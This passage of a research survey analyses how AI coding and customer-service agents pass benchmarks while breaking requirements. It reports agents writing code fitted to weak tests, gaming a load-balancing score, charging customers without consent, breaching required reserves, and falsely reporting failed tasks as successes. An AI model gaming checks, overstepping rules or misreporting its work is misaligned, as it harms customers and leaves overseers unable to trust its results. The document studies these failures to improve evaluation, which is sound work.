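| evaluation gap | *E* accepts a program that violates *R* under *M* | no test tries a refund of exactly $50 |

The database case does not separate the first two gaps as cleanly as the table suggests. An example specification from the Jitskit work already requires a read to return the last value written. Testing that requirement with unpredictable values would have been enough to reject the shortcut, so the model gap alone could explain the failure. Krentsel and colleagues give a clearer case of a requirement gap. A program meant to balance work among the parts of a language model improved its score by sending some parts no work. More realistic test conditions would not have helped, because the program was not required to send work to every part.

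The distinction is mainly useful for choosing a remedy. Only the people who want the software can say whether the requirements match their intent, while realistic trials and live operation show whether the assumed conditions were right. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) likewise assigns the requirement gap to human approval and the model gap to evidence from production. More agents reviewing the code may catch ordinary bugs, but if they work from the same incomplete requirements, they can miss the same omission.

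Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify either gap as closed for a system in an open, changing world. People often discover what they want only when they see the program behave. A shop might realize that it wants human approval only after an agent processes its first four-figure refund. Even a more detailed description of the world is still a model and may leave something out. Both gaps can close when the job is small and fixed. For a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, the requirement is (*x* + *y*) mod 256, and there are only 65,536 pairs of inputs to check. Even then, the gaps close only for the sum, not for the circuit's speed or power consumption.

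### TestJack's second look at passing code

Most benchmarks fix their tests before any agent attempts the task, so the tests catch only the mistakes that their authors foresaw. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, instead wrote new tests after seeing each patch. They gathered 8,862 trials by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five coding benchmarks. The official tests had passed 4,487 of them. TestJack re-examined every pass in five steps:

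1. An auditing agent, running on GPT-5.5, sets up three copies of the project: one with the patch, one with the benchmark's reference solution and one with neither.
2. It splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover.
3. It looks for code that the official tests never run, for code written to fit the tests, and for other defects.
4. For each suspected defect, it writes a test that the reference solution passes and the patch fails.
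5. A second agent compares each new test with the task description and discards any that demand something the description does not require.

TestJack refutes a pass if the patch fails at least one test that holds up when checked against the reference solution and the task description. The first check guards against tests with a wrong expected answer, and the second against tests that require an arbitrary choice made in the reference, such as the exact wording of an error message. When a requirement is only implied and most models skip it, TestJack attributes the failure to the description rather than the patch.

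It refuted 1,545 passes, or 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Trials | Passes | Refuted | Share of passes refuted | Success rate before and after | Share of wrong trials that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% | 27% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% | 25% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% | 23% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% | 24% |
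| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% | 24% |
| All | 8,862 | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% | 26% |

The two SWE-bench rows cover a single model, GPT-5.6-sol, whose score would drop by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 15 on SWE-bench Pro. The other rows combine several models. DeepSWE accounted for 80% of all refutations. On the other four benchmarks combined, 18.6% of passes were refuted.

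DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon have the highest shares of refuted passes, although their designers wrote the tests from scratch to avoid weak ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that careful test design does not remove the problem. However, the last column shows refuted passes as a share of all wrong trials, counting every official fail as wrong, and this share is close to a quarter on all five benchmarks, which suggests that these tests are not unusually weak. Refuted passes make up a larger share of passes on DeepSWE mainly because agents fail more often there.

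One refuted patch was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to record the image files for each album so that users could see alternative covers. The agent's code collected the file names but never created the database column to hold them. The one graded test checked only that a folder scan found "cover.jpg", which doesn't require the column. The test ran 6.7% of the lines the patch added. Some of the project's existing tests would have failed on the missing column, but the benchmark did not run them.

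In another task, from the Open Library website, the code had to move readers' notes from one book record to another and report how many could not be moved. The agent's code reported one failure however many there were, and it passed because the official test contained only one. Yao and colleagues don't claim that the agent meant to cheat, because the example in the task description mentions "one failure". These are real attempts by agents, unlike the incomplete DeepSWE patches that Zhang and colleagues constructed to test the same benchmark's graders.

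Every refutation comes with a test that anyone can run, which makes it stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion. But a language model decided whether each test reflected a real requirement, and the audit is most likely to be wrong there. The risk is visible in a cheaper version of TestJack, which audits a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the full audit's refutations at 15.4% of the cost, but the full audit confirmed only 49.2% of the cheaper version's refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions. In one DeepSWE task, all 30 audited patches failed a new test because the description never defined a setting, and the agents used one reasonable meaning while the reference solution used another. The cheaper version found at least one such ambiguity in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE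 tasks.

The audit also re-examined only passes, so it could lower scores but not raise them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project) to check that particular change. Such tests can reject a different solution that is just as good. The 33.2% success rate therefore excludes suspected false passes but does not add back correct solutions that the tests rejected.

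### Whether maintainers would merge the code

TestJack checks only whether the code does what the task required, but maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests, which it had not seen, in 38% of its attempts.

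METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had faulty or missing documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two were hard to read or maintain, and one did not implement the main function correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. Four patches is a very small sample, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

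The later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), addresses both problems. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. Most of these patches had passed the official tests. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

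METR uses that 68% to correct for the maintainers' strictness. If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, METR divides by 0.68 and reports 50%. After this correction, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests still would not be merged. The merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test-based score, compared with 35 points without the correction.

The maintainers objected to code that was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, to changes that broke other code, and to patches that did not fix the reported problem. Only the last two objections mean that the software misbehaved. This helps explain why METR found half of the passing patches unacceptable while TestJack refuted only 7.6% of passes on the same benchmark. The two studies also used different models. The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues,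 and found a valid patch for only one issue. It therefore seems reasonable to treat most failed patches on this benchmark as wrong.

Maintainers also wanted changes to about a third of the 47 human patches, even though these were finished work that the projects had already accepted. This limits what we can conclude about agents from the comparison. A human developer normally revises a patch after getting comments, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback. Nobody tested human first drafts under the same conditions. METR makes the same point and does not claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, since better instructions or a round of review might fix many of the faults.

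Strict reviewers alone do not explain the difference. METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. By that lower standard, the agents' scores were still about half of their test-based scores. The lack of feedback remains a possible explanation. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so the figures may not hold for current agents. METR found some signs that the gap was growing over time, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best when released.

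### What a formal proof settles

A formal proof also covers untested inputs. The developer writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the code must do. A proof checker such as Lean then verifies every step of an argument that the code meets the specification on all inputs. Krentsel and colleagues note that a sound proof closes the evaluation gap but leaves the requirement and model gaps open. For example, a proof that the shop's code never pays more than $50 without approval would also hold for code that never pays anyone.

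*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can write both the code and the proofs for whole projects. It has 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in Lean. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, fully completed 27 projects.

People had reviewed the specifications by hand, but some were still wrong. Vero therefore also accepts proofs that the benchmark is faulty because no code could satisfy a specification, several specifications contradict one another, or the reference code violates one. While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues used this audit to find 38 faulty specifications in nine of the 43 projects, and repaired them before testing the agents. Eighteen contained a definition translated wrongly from the original project, 17 lacked a necessary condition, two did not match the reference code, and one conflicted directly with another specification.

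The conflict concerned Base64, a way of writing data as text. One specification required the program to accept the character "=" as padding, while another required it to reject a range of characters that included "=", so no program could satisfy both. In a different project, three specifications were false unless two inputs had the same length, a condition nobody had written down. Ye and colleagues' first attempt to repair four other specifications in that project was also wrong, and a second auditing agent caught the error.

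The audit can find a specification that is impossible to meet or that the reference code violates. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show that a specification is complete or matches what people wanted. One Vero project assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference code uses a well-known efficient method and is 409 lines long. Three of the agents submitted 164 lines that try every assignment, and proved that their code met all 19 specifications. The code gives the right answer for any input, but with 20 workers it would have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments. None of the specifications required the program to finish in a reasonable time.

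## Correct final states reached by breaking the rules

An account holds $60, and its owner must keep at least $20 in it at all times. The owner asks an agent to correct some interest charges and to pay an accountant $60 at once and another $40 within two minutes. Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *BizAgentBench*, report what one agent did:

| Event | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | $60.00 |
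| the agent pays the accountant $60 | $0.00 |
| a refund of $18.66 arrives | $18.66 |
| the agent posts an interest correction of $50 | $68.66 |
| the agent pays the accountant $40 | $28.66 |

The accountant has the full $100 and the closing balance is above $20, so the run passes a check of the final state. But the first payment emptied the account, a breach that money arriving later could not undo. The payment tool accepted the call, so no error message revealed the breach. This run is a corrupt success, which is the reverse of a false success, where the agent reports that it finished a task but the environment shows that it did not.

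### Requirements that concern the history

Let *b*(*s*) be the balance in state *s*. A final-state grader can test whether *b*(*s*ₙ) ≥ 20. The owner's requirement is stronger:

*b*(*s*ᵢ) ≥ 20 for every *i* from 0 to *n*

The closing balance alone is not enough to determine this. The shop's approval rule also concerns the history, but it has a different form. It requires every refund above $50 to be approved before it is issued.

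*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that blocks forbidden tool calls. Its rules use three operators to check the history. "Once" means that a certain event, such as an approval, happened earlier. "Previous" means that something was true at the last relevant event. "Since" means that a condition has held continuously from some earlier event until now. A rule can also restrict these operators to events about the same record, so that an approval for a desk order does not permit a refund on a lamp.

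The checker needs the state at each step. Suppose the shop allows refunds only on open complaints. A correct agent issues the refund and then closes the complaint. A checker that applied the rule to the final state would find a refund on a closed complaint and wrongly fail the run. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) avoids this by replaying the recorded calls on a fresh copy of the environment and testing each rule against the state at the moment of the call.

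Some rules also cover several actions together, such as a refund limit that an agent could evade with two refunds of $40 on one order. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that break a policy even though every step complies, and lists cumulative sums as one form. The shop's checker has to add up the refunds on each order to catch this.

How much of the history the final state preserves depends partly on what the environment stores. If a bank keeps a ledger with the time of every entry, a grader can recompute each balance from the final state alone. But a ledger doesn't record what the agent told the customer before the customer agreed to a payment, so the grader needs the conversation to check that.

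### How BizAgentBench checks a run

BizAgentBench has 50 tasks that Zhao and colleagues modelled on the procedures of a large payments company. The agent works with 789 documents, some of them outdated, and 601 business tools, and it talks to a simulated customer. A run succeeds only if it passes three groups of checks:

Success = goals met ∧ process requirements met ∧ protected things untouched

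Goal checks require evidence that the requested result exists. For a payment, this evidence can be the settlement receipt and its time, so a payment that the system has only accepted does not count.

**Process requirements.** To check that the agent kept a required reserve, the program computes the balance after each relevant change. To check an approval, it confirms that an authorized person approved the payment beforehand, on the same terms. If the amount changes after the approval, the agent needs a new approval.

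Some checks look for prohibited side effects, such as changes to records that the agent had to leave alone. They are much like the tests for collateral changes in final-state graders.

All the checks are programs that read business records, ledgers, receipts and event histories, and none uses a model judge. Each task has a reference run, but the grader never compares the agent's steps with it. The agent can consult the records in any order and make the payments in any order that keeps the balance at $20 or more.

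Zhao and colleagues tested the grader on valid alternatives to the reference run and on runs that each broke a particular rule. The grader had to fail a run that dipped below the reserve, even if later entries restored the balance. It also had to keep the same verdict when a run included a permitted retry that had no further effect. Five researchers and a team of business experts then reviewed the tasks and checks.

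The results for the seven models that reached the goals in more than a tenth of their runs are:

| Model | Goals met | All three groups passed | Runs that met the goals but failed another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 0 of 32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% | 5 of 97 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.0% | 43.3% | 7 of 72 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 43.3% | 5 of 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.3% | 39.3% | 3 of 62 |
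| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% | 14 of 63 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38.0% | 38.0% | 0 of 19 |

The two strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, each missed the goals in more than a third of their runs, and corrupt success was much rarer. Claude Opus 5 broke no process or protection rule in the 32 runs that met the goals, though with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 9%. GPT-6 Sol broke a rule in about 5% of the runs that met the goals. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, did so in 22%, so a grader that checked only goals would overstate its success rate by more than nine percentage points.

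Some of these breaches had no effect. In eight of Qwen's 14 runs, the agent tried to carry out a request before it had the required approval, and the tool refused. If those eight runs had no other fault, ignoring refused attempts would raise Qwen's score from 32.7% to 38.0%. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) counts only forbidden actions that took effect. A refused payment matters little to the customer, but a developer who plans to connect the agent to a tool without an approval check should count the attempt, because that tool would send the payment. Most of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's breaches were more serious, because the balance fell below the reserve in four of its five runs.

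### Comparing what the agent saw, said and did

BizAgentBench does not check whether the agent told the customer the truth. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, include this in a method they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It has four consistency checks:

| Check | What it compares | A failure in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| policy compliance | the rules and the agent's actions | the agent refunds $80 without approval |
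| policy faithfulness | the rules and what the agent says about them | the agent says the shop never refunds lamps |
| execution consistency | what the agent says it did and its tool calls | the agent says it closed the complaint but made no such call |
| data faithfulness | the tools' results and what the agent reports | the agent reads $80 and tells the customer $90 |

Two further checks test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered every direct question. A run counts as a success only if it passes the benchmark's own grader and all six checks. A language model, GPT-5, judges the six checks using the policy, the expected result and the full transcript.

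Cao and colleagues tested three models on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, with four runs per task. In the table, "before" is the benchmark's own score, and "after" is the score when all six checks must also pass.

| Model and domain | Success before → after | Successes judged corrupt | All four runs succeed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% → 58% | 27% | 58% → 24% |
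| GPT-5, airline | 60% → 44% | 27% | 44% → 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% → 27% | 56% | 31% → 4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% → 30% | 38% | 28% → 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% → 16% | 76% | 46% → 3% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% → 9% | 78% | 18% → 2% |

The extra checks lower measured reliability most, because a breach in any one of the four runs fails the task. GPT-5 still completed 87% of the retail tasks correctly in at least one run, but only 24% in all four. The checks also put Mistral-Large-3 behind Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks, though it was ahead on the benchmark's own score.

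In one of the airline cases, a customer wanted to upgrade from basic economy to economy. Mistral's agent estimated the new fare without looking it up and quoted an extra charge of $69, which the customer accepted. The system then charged $209. The database matched the expected state because the customer was supposed to get the upgrade and $209 was its real price, even though the customer had never agreed to pay that much.

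Cao and colleagues also accuse the agent of inventing the old fare of $131, since the customer had originally paid $161. This is doubtful because the new fare was $340, and subtracting the $209 charge leaves exactly $131, so the booking system seems to have used the same figure as the agent. Whether or not the agent invented the fare, it broke the rules by proceeding without consent.

In another case, Kimi's agent changed a booking correctly but told the customer that a flight leaving at 11 p.m. would leave at 5 p.m. The new fare was cheaper, and the customer had asked for the $2,580 refund on a travel certificate. When the system rejected the certificate, the agent put the refund on a gift card without asking. The expected database state happened to use the gift card, so the run received full marks.

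### How far the 131 reviewed cases support the result

The judge flagged 131 airline runs as corrupt successes. Cao and colleagues read all of them and confirmed 124, or 95%. In the other seven, the judge had made mistakes such as treating a correct refusal as an approval, or had blamed the agent for something the simulator did. A separate check of 150 randomly chosen judgments confirmed 89%.

This is good evidence that most of the flags identify real problems. It doesn't show how many corrupt successes the judge missed, because all 131 cases were runs it had flagged. The true share could therefore be higher than reported. The full review also covered only the airline tasks.

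A few of the confirmed cases are weaker than they look. Sometimes the simulated customer wrote "go ahead" in the same message that ended the conversation, so the agent had no turn in which to act. Cao and colleagues recognize this problem in several runs, but in one Mistral run they count the missing action against the agent, even though the simulator caused it. That run is still a corrupt success because it had other faults, including giving the price for one passenger, $1,197, as the price for three.

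Most of the breaches concerned what the agents said. Only 50 of the 131 cases involved policy compliance, and some of those were offers that the agent never carried out. The others involved wrong statements about rules, prices or flights, promises without a matching action, or ignored wishes and questions. Such statements can do harm, as the $69 quote did, but "78% corrupt" does not mean that the agent usually performed forbidden actions.

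### Rules extracted from the agent's instructions

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into rules. For the airline agent in τ²-bench, this produced 68 rules about its messages and 36 about the order of its steps. AgentPex also predicts a plan for each task. A model then compares the recorded run with the rules and the plan. This takes about nine model calls and 139 seconds per run, and costs about $0.02.

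AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect benchmark score. Of the 723 violations recorded for this model, 449 (62%) were of a single rule in the agent's instructions, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

The breach occurred in 128 of Claude's 140 runs. Even if all 12 runs without it had perfect scores, 46 of the 58 perfect runs would contain it. So at least 46 of the 48 flagged runs contain it, although some of those may have had other faults too. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many runs would still be flagged if this rule were dropped. Claude's habit is also weak evidence about agents in general, since GPT-4.1 committed the breach only 29 times and o4-mini never did.

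The other violations vary in seriousness. Claude added up prices itself 11 times when its instructions required the calculator tool, and seven times it offered a comment, such as that an itinerary "now makes more sense". It also skipped 30 checks of the database after making a change. Reading a record back is good practice, but in the example Sharma and colleagues describe, this check came from AgentPex's predicted plan rather than from a rule the airline wrote. In the most serious violation, o4-mini changed customers' accounts seven times without first verifying who they were. A total that counts these changes together with comments about itineraries is hard to interpret.

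### CXBench's separate verdicts

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 120 customer-service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare, telecommunications, utilities and government benefits, with rules taken mostly from regulations. In one task, a customer phones the bank to report an unauthorized transaction. If the bank wants written confirmation, a US regulation requires it to tell the customer so and give the address to send it to. An agent that files the dispute correctly but leaves out this notice passes on outcome but fails on process.

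The process verdict requires a run to pass two checks. First, a program applies 53 rules about matters such as the order of steps, the agent's permissions and whether the submitted form matches the one the customer confirmed. A language model then checks a list of requirements that depend on meaning, such as a ban on misleading promises.

Of 840 runs by seven models, 582 passed on outcome, but only 116 of those also passed on process. The other 466, or 80% of the runs that passed on outcome, were corrupt successes by this standard. The gap was widest in banking, where 94% of runs had the right outcome but only 6% passed both tests. Judging process separately also distinguishes models with equal outcome scores. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 passed both tests in 21.7% of runs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 13.3%.

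The model judge alone rejected 329 of the 466 runs. The programmed rules rejected the other 137, whether or not the judge agreed. Without the judge, the share of corrupt successes would be 24% instead of 80%.

The judge may still have been right in the 329 cases. An expert labelled 120 runs and agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 failure verdicts. The judge also passed 10 runs that the expert failed, so it was slightly too lenient on this sample. However, Yu and colleagues had used the same runs to refine the judge, and only one expert labelled them. On a subset of 720 runs, replacing the judge with a newer model only raised the share that passed both tests from 13.9% to 14.7%.

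A strict rule for combining the findings matters more. The judge labels each finding as critical, major or minor, but a single minor one is enough to fail the run. Long runs and long checklists make this harsh. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a checker that examines *n* calls and wrongly flags each with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a compliant run is

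1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 15 calls and an error rate of 2% per call, the chance of at least one error is 26%. Likewise, an agent that commits a trivial but genuine breach in 2% of its calls would fail about a quarter of its runs.

A few grading rules can greatly change how many runs pass, as an experiment with GPT-5.4 shows. Normally in CXBench, the agent prepares a form, the customer confirms it and the benchmark's software submits it. Yu and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent had tools to submit the form itself. The agent's outcomes were about as good as before, but the share of runs that passed both tests fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. The grader still contained a rule that the agent must never submit forms. Dropping only that rule raised the share to 7.5%, and also dropping the related checks on confirmation raised it to 18.3%.

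The ban on submitting forms made no sense once the agent had tools for submitting them, so failures under that rule are not evidence about the agent. The confirmation checks are different because a customer may care a great deal whether the agent submitted exactly what they had approved. A single percentage for "process" combines both kinds of failure, so readers can't tell how many of each there were.

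### Why the rates differ so much

The studies give very different figures for the share of outwardly successful runs that broke a rule:

| Study | Who decides | What can count as a breach | Successes with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, all ten models | programs | missing approvals, broken limits, prohibited side effects | 38 of 428 (9%) |
| Yu and colleagues, programmed rules only | programs | wrong order, missing permissions, unconfirmed values | 137 of 582 (24%) |
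| Yu and colleagues, full grader | programs and a model | the same, and every item on a checklist | 466 of 582 (80%) |
| Cao and colleagues | a model | forbidden actions, wrong statements, ignored wishes or questions | 27% to 78% |
| Sharma and colleagues, Claude only | a model | rules in the instructions, steps in a predicted plan | 48 of 58 (83%) |

The tasks and models differ too, so we cannot tell from the table alone how much of the difference comes from using a model judge and how much from counting more kinds of breach. Sankar and colleagues kept the tasks and models constant by applying both kinds of check to the same runs, in which five Qwen models worked on τ²-bench without the blocking program. Replaying the runs under exact rules revealed at least 33 forbidden calls that had changed something, in 28 runs, or about 2% of the total. A model judge that looked for executed calls that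 broke the policy flagged 9.7% of the runs, nearly five times as many.

Part of this difference comes from rules that the program did not cover. When Sankar and colleagues switched on the blocking, no forbidden call got through, yet the judge still flagged 5.6% of runs. Each flag was either a breach of an uncoded rule or a mistake by the judge. Sankar and colleagues call the judge's rate approximate because the judge can miss evidence that the program checks. The program's count of violations is therefore a minimum, while the judge's rate could be too high or too low.

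Even 9.7% is far below the rates that Cao and colleagues found on the closely related τ-bench. The figures aren't fully comparable because one is a share of all runs and the other a share of successes. The Qwen study judged only executed calls, whereas Cao and colleagues also counted what the agent said. This difference, together with the human reviews that upheld most of the judges' flags, suggests that the high rates come mainly from a broad definition of a breach and less from judges flagging violations that didn't occur.

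The age of the models probably matters too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the three models that Cao and colleagues tested are well behind Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, which rarely broke a rule on the way to a goal in BizAgentBench. But nobody has yet tested the newest models with the broader checks, so their low rates of rule-breaking may also reflect BizAgentBench's narrower checks.

Programmed checks require someone to decide what each rule means and which record proves compliance, and rules about tone or misleading promises may never fit into a program. AgentPex can start from the agent's instructions alone and costs two cents a run. It would make sense to use programs to check the reserve, the approval and the amount the customer agreed to, and a model to check the wording of messages.

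### When a rule is part of the task

Sharma and colleagues ask how designers should distinguish commands that an agent must obey from advisory instructions. An agent that adds $248 and $259 without the calculator gets the correct total, $507, and saves a tool call, but it breaks a written rule.

A correct result does not excuse every breach. The shop requires approval for refunds above $50 to prevent wrong or fraudulent ones, but most refunds issued without approval will be neither. An agent that skips the approval will usually still reach a correct result, so the outcomes of a few runs are weak evidence of the danger. The same applies to the $20 reserve, which exists to cover an unexpected charge when the account would otherwise be empty.

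One workable test is whether the person responsible for the rule would reject the work, or want to reverse it, after learning of the breach. The airline would probably have to return the difference between $69 and $209. It would not reinstate a cancelled flight just because the agent had called the new itinerary more sensible. When an agent sends text and a tool call in one message, the answer depends on the software. If the chat window drops text that arrives with a tool call, the customer could miss a warning about a fee, so the rule is part of the task. If the window shows both, the rule is only a style convention.

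*AgentTrustCI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should fetch a product directly from a catalogue but first searches for it. The product description is correct either way. The extra search might be harmless, or it might cost money or expose other products' data, and the recorded run rarely shows which. The owner of the workflow has to decide whether the search is acceptable and record the decision in the test.

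A rule must also be clear for a grader to enforce it. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines airline tasks in which the written policy allows more than one reading, so a benchmark may count an agent's reasonable decision as an error. The maintainers of τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven the paper had identified. They changed the customers' instructions or the expected actions, but not the policy. Two tasks that depend on the same clause now have opposite answers, with a workaround permitted in one and refused in the other.

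A related difficulty in CXBench involves an insurance rule that requires agents to read a summary of the policy before checking whether the caller may report a claim. This order comes from an insurer's workflow, and Yu and colleagues point out that the cited regulations do not prescribe it. Agents broke the rule in 47 of the 466 corrupt successes. An insurer may have good reasons to insist on the order, but calling all 466 runs non-compliant in a "regulated" task could lead readers to assume that the agents broke the law.

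Graders can account for these differences without ignoring minor breaches. The checker in AgentPolicyForge discards findings that rest on optional instructions or on rules that do not apply. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk. Sharma and colleagues recommend assigning severity levels and removing duplicates, since one mistake can break several extracted rules and be penalized more than once. They also warn that developers who get an alert for every stylistic slip will stop reading the alerts.

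For the refund agent, the shop could fail any run with a missing approval, a payment the customer had not agreed to or a false statement about the refund. It could record unnecessary lookups and badly timed messages separately. The distinction matters even more if the shop trains the agent on the verdicts. Under an all-or-nothing grade, a run whose only fault is a badly timed message scores zero, the same as a run in which the agent paid out $80 without approval.

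## The agent's own report and the model judge as evidence

The cheapest evidence about an agent's work is the message in which the agent reports on it. The shop gets this message without doing anything extra, and the customer may never see any other account of the refund. The report and the environment can combine in four ways:

| | The agent says the task is done | The agent doesn't say so |
|---|---|---|
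| **The goal holds** | accurate report | missed success: the $80 refund exists, but the agent says it failed or never reports |
| **The goal does not hold** | false success | honest failure, or no report |

A corrupt success belongs in the top row because the required state exists, regardless of how the agent reached it. A final-state grader that ignores the agent's messages gives both cells in a row the same result, so evaluating the agent's reports requires a second score.

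### Reaching a goal and recognizing it

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, use two such scores in VIGIL, a benchmark of 1,000 household tasks in simulated homes. The tasks include finding an object, switching on a lamp and moving things between containers. At each step the agent gets one picture from its own viewpoint, and nothing tells it whether its last action worked. To end a task it has to submit a report, such as "success", "fail" or, if the question was about the state of a lamp, "on" or "off". A program compares this report with the hidden state of the simulation and computes:

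*W* = 1 if the goal holds in the final state, and 0 otherwise

*B* = 1 if *W* = 1 and the agent ended with a report that matches the state, and 0 otherwise

An agent that fails and correctly reports "fail" still gets *B* = 0, so *B* measures success plus a correct report, not honesty. The table gives the results for five of the 20 models, in tasks out of 1,000:

| Model | Reached the goal | Also reported it correctly | Difference |
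|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 13 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 33 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 225 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 247 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 41 |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal about equally often, but InternVL reported it correctly in fewer than half of those cases. In 201 of the 399 cases where InternVL reached the goal, it ran out of steps without submitting a report. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept moving around.

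A model can have a small difference between the two scores and still give unreliable reports. Claude Sonnet 4 lost only 41 tasks this way, but it submitted 699 false reports. At most 41 of those came from tasks where it reached the goal, so at least 658 of its 748 failures (88%) ended with a false report. By the same arithmetic, at least 55% of the failures of Gemini, the best model, ended with one.

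Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents would report better if they knew more about their actions. They told the agents when an object was out of reach or something blocked their path, but not whether they had reached the goal. Gemini then reached the goal 13.9 percentage points more often, and its correctly reported successes rose by almost as much. Claude Sonnet 4 submitted false reports 23 points less often, but it more often submitted no report, and its correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9 points. Better information about single actions therefore helped mainly models that already recognized when they had finished.

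These rates probably don't apply to an agent that works in a shop's software. That agent gets a response to each call and can look up the refund before it writes to the customer, while the agents in VIGIL had to judge from pictures.

### Failures that agents reported as successes

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success in customer service, using 9,876 runs by eight models from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench. The benchmark's grader had failed 1,730 of them. Advani searched the agent's last message in each failed run for phrases that signal completion, such as "successfully", "refund of $" or "you're all set", and phrases that signal failure or a handover, such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" or "shall I proceed". A failed run counts as a false success if the message contains only completion phrases, as an honest failure if it contains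 only failure or handover phrases, and as ambiguous if it contains both or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
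| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 6% |

The share of failures that an agent reports as successes can be high even if the agent hardly ever fails. A customer who has just read "your refund has been processed" needs to know how often such messages are false. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, 616 of the 8,762 claims were false, or about 7%.

Advani repeated the measurement on AppWorld, where the agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so its wording doesn't need to be interpreted. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail", so Advani left them out, along with runs with no status. That left 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had written "success".

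The two figures for failures, 36% and 75.8%, differ by a factor of about two, but the agents' claims of success differ much more in reliability. According to Advani's counts, the two AppWorld designs wrote "success" in 2,014 runs, so about 71% of their claims were false, compared with roughly 7% on τ²-bench. The AppWorld agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, which failed most of the tasks. As with a grader's pass, how much to trust an agent's claim depends heavily on how often the agent fails.

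A person read 200 of the labelled τ²-bench runs and confirmed 92 of 100 false successes and 91 of 100 honest failures. The sample contained no ambiguous runs. Some errors are predictable because the phrase list includes "has been" on its own, so a message that a request "has been declined" would count as a claim of completion.

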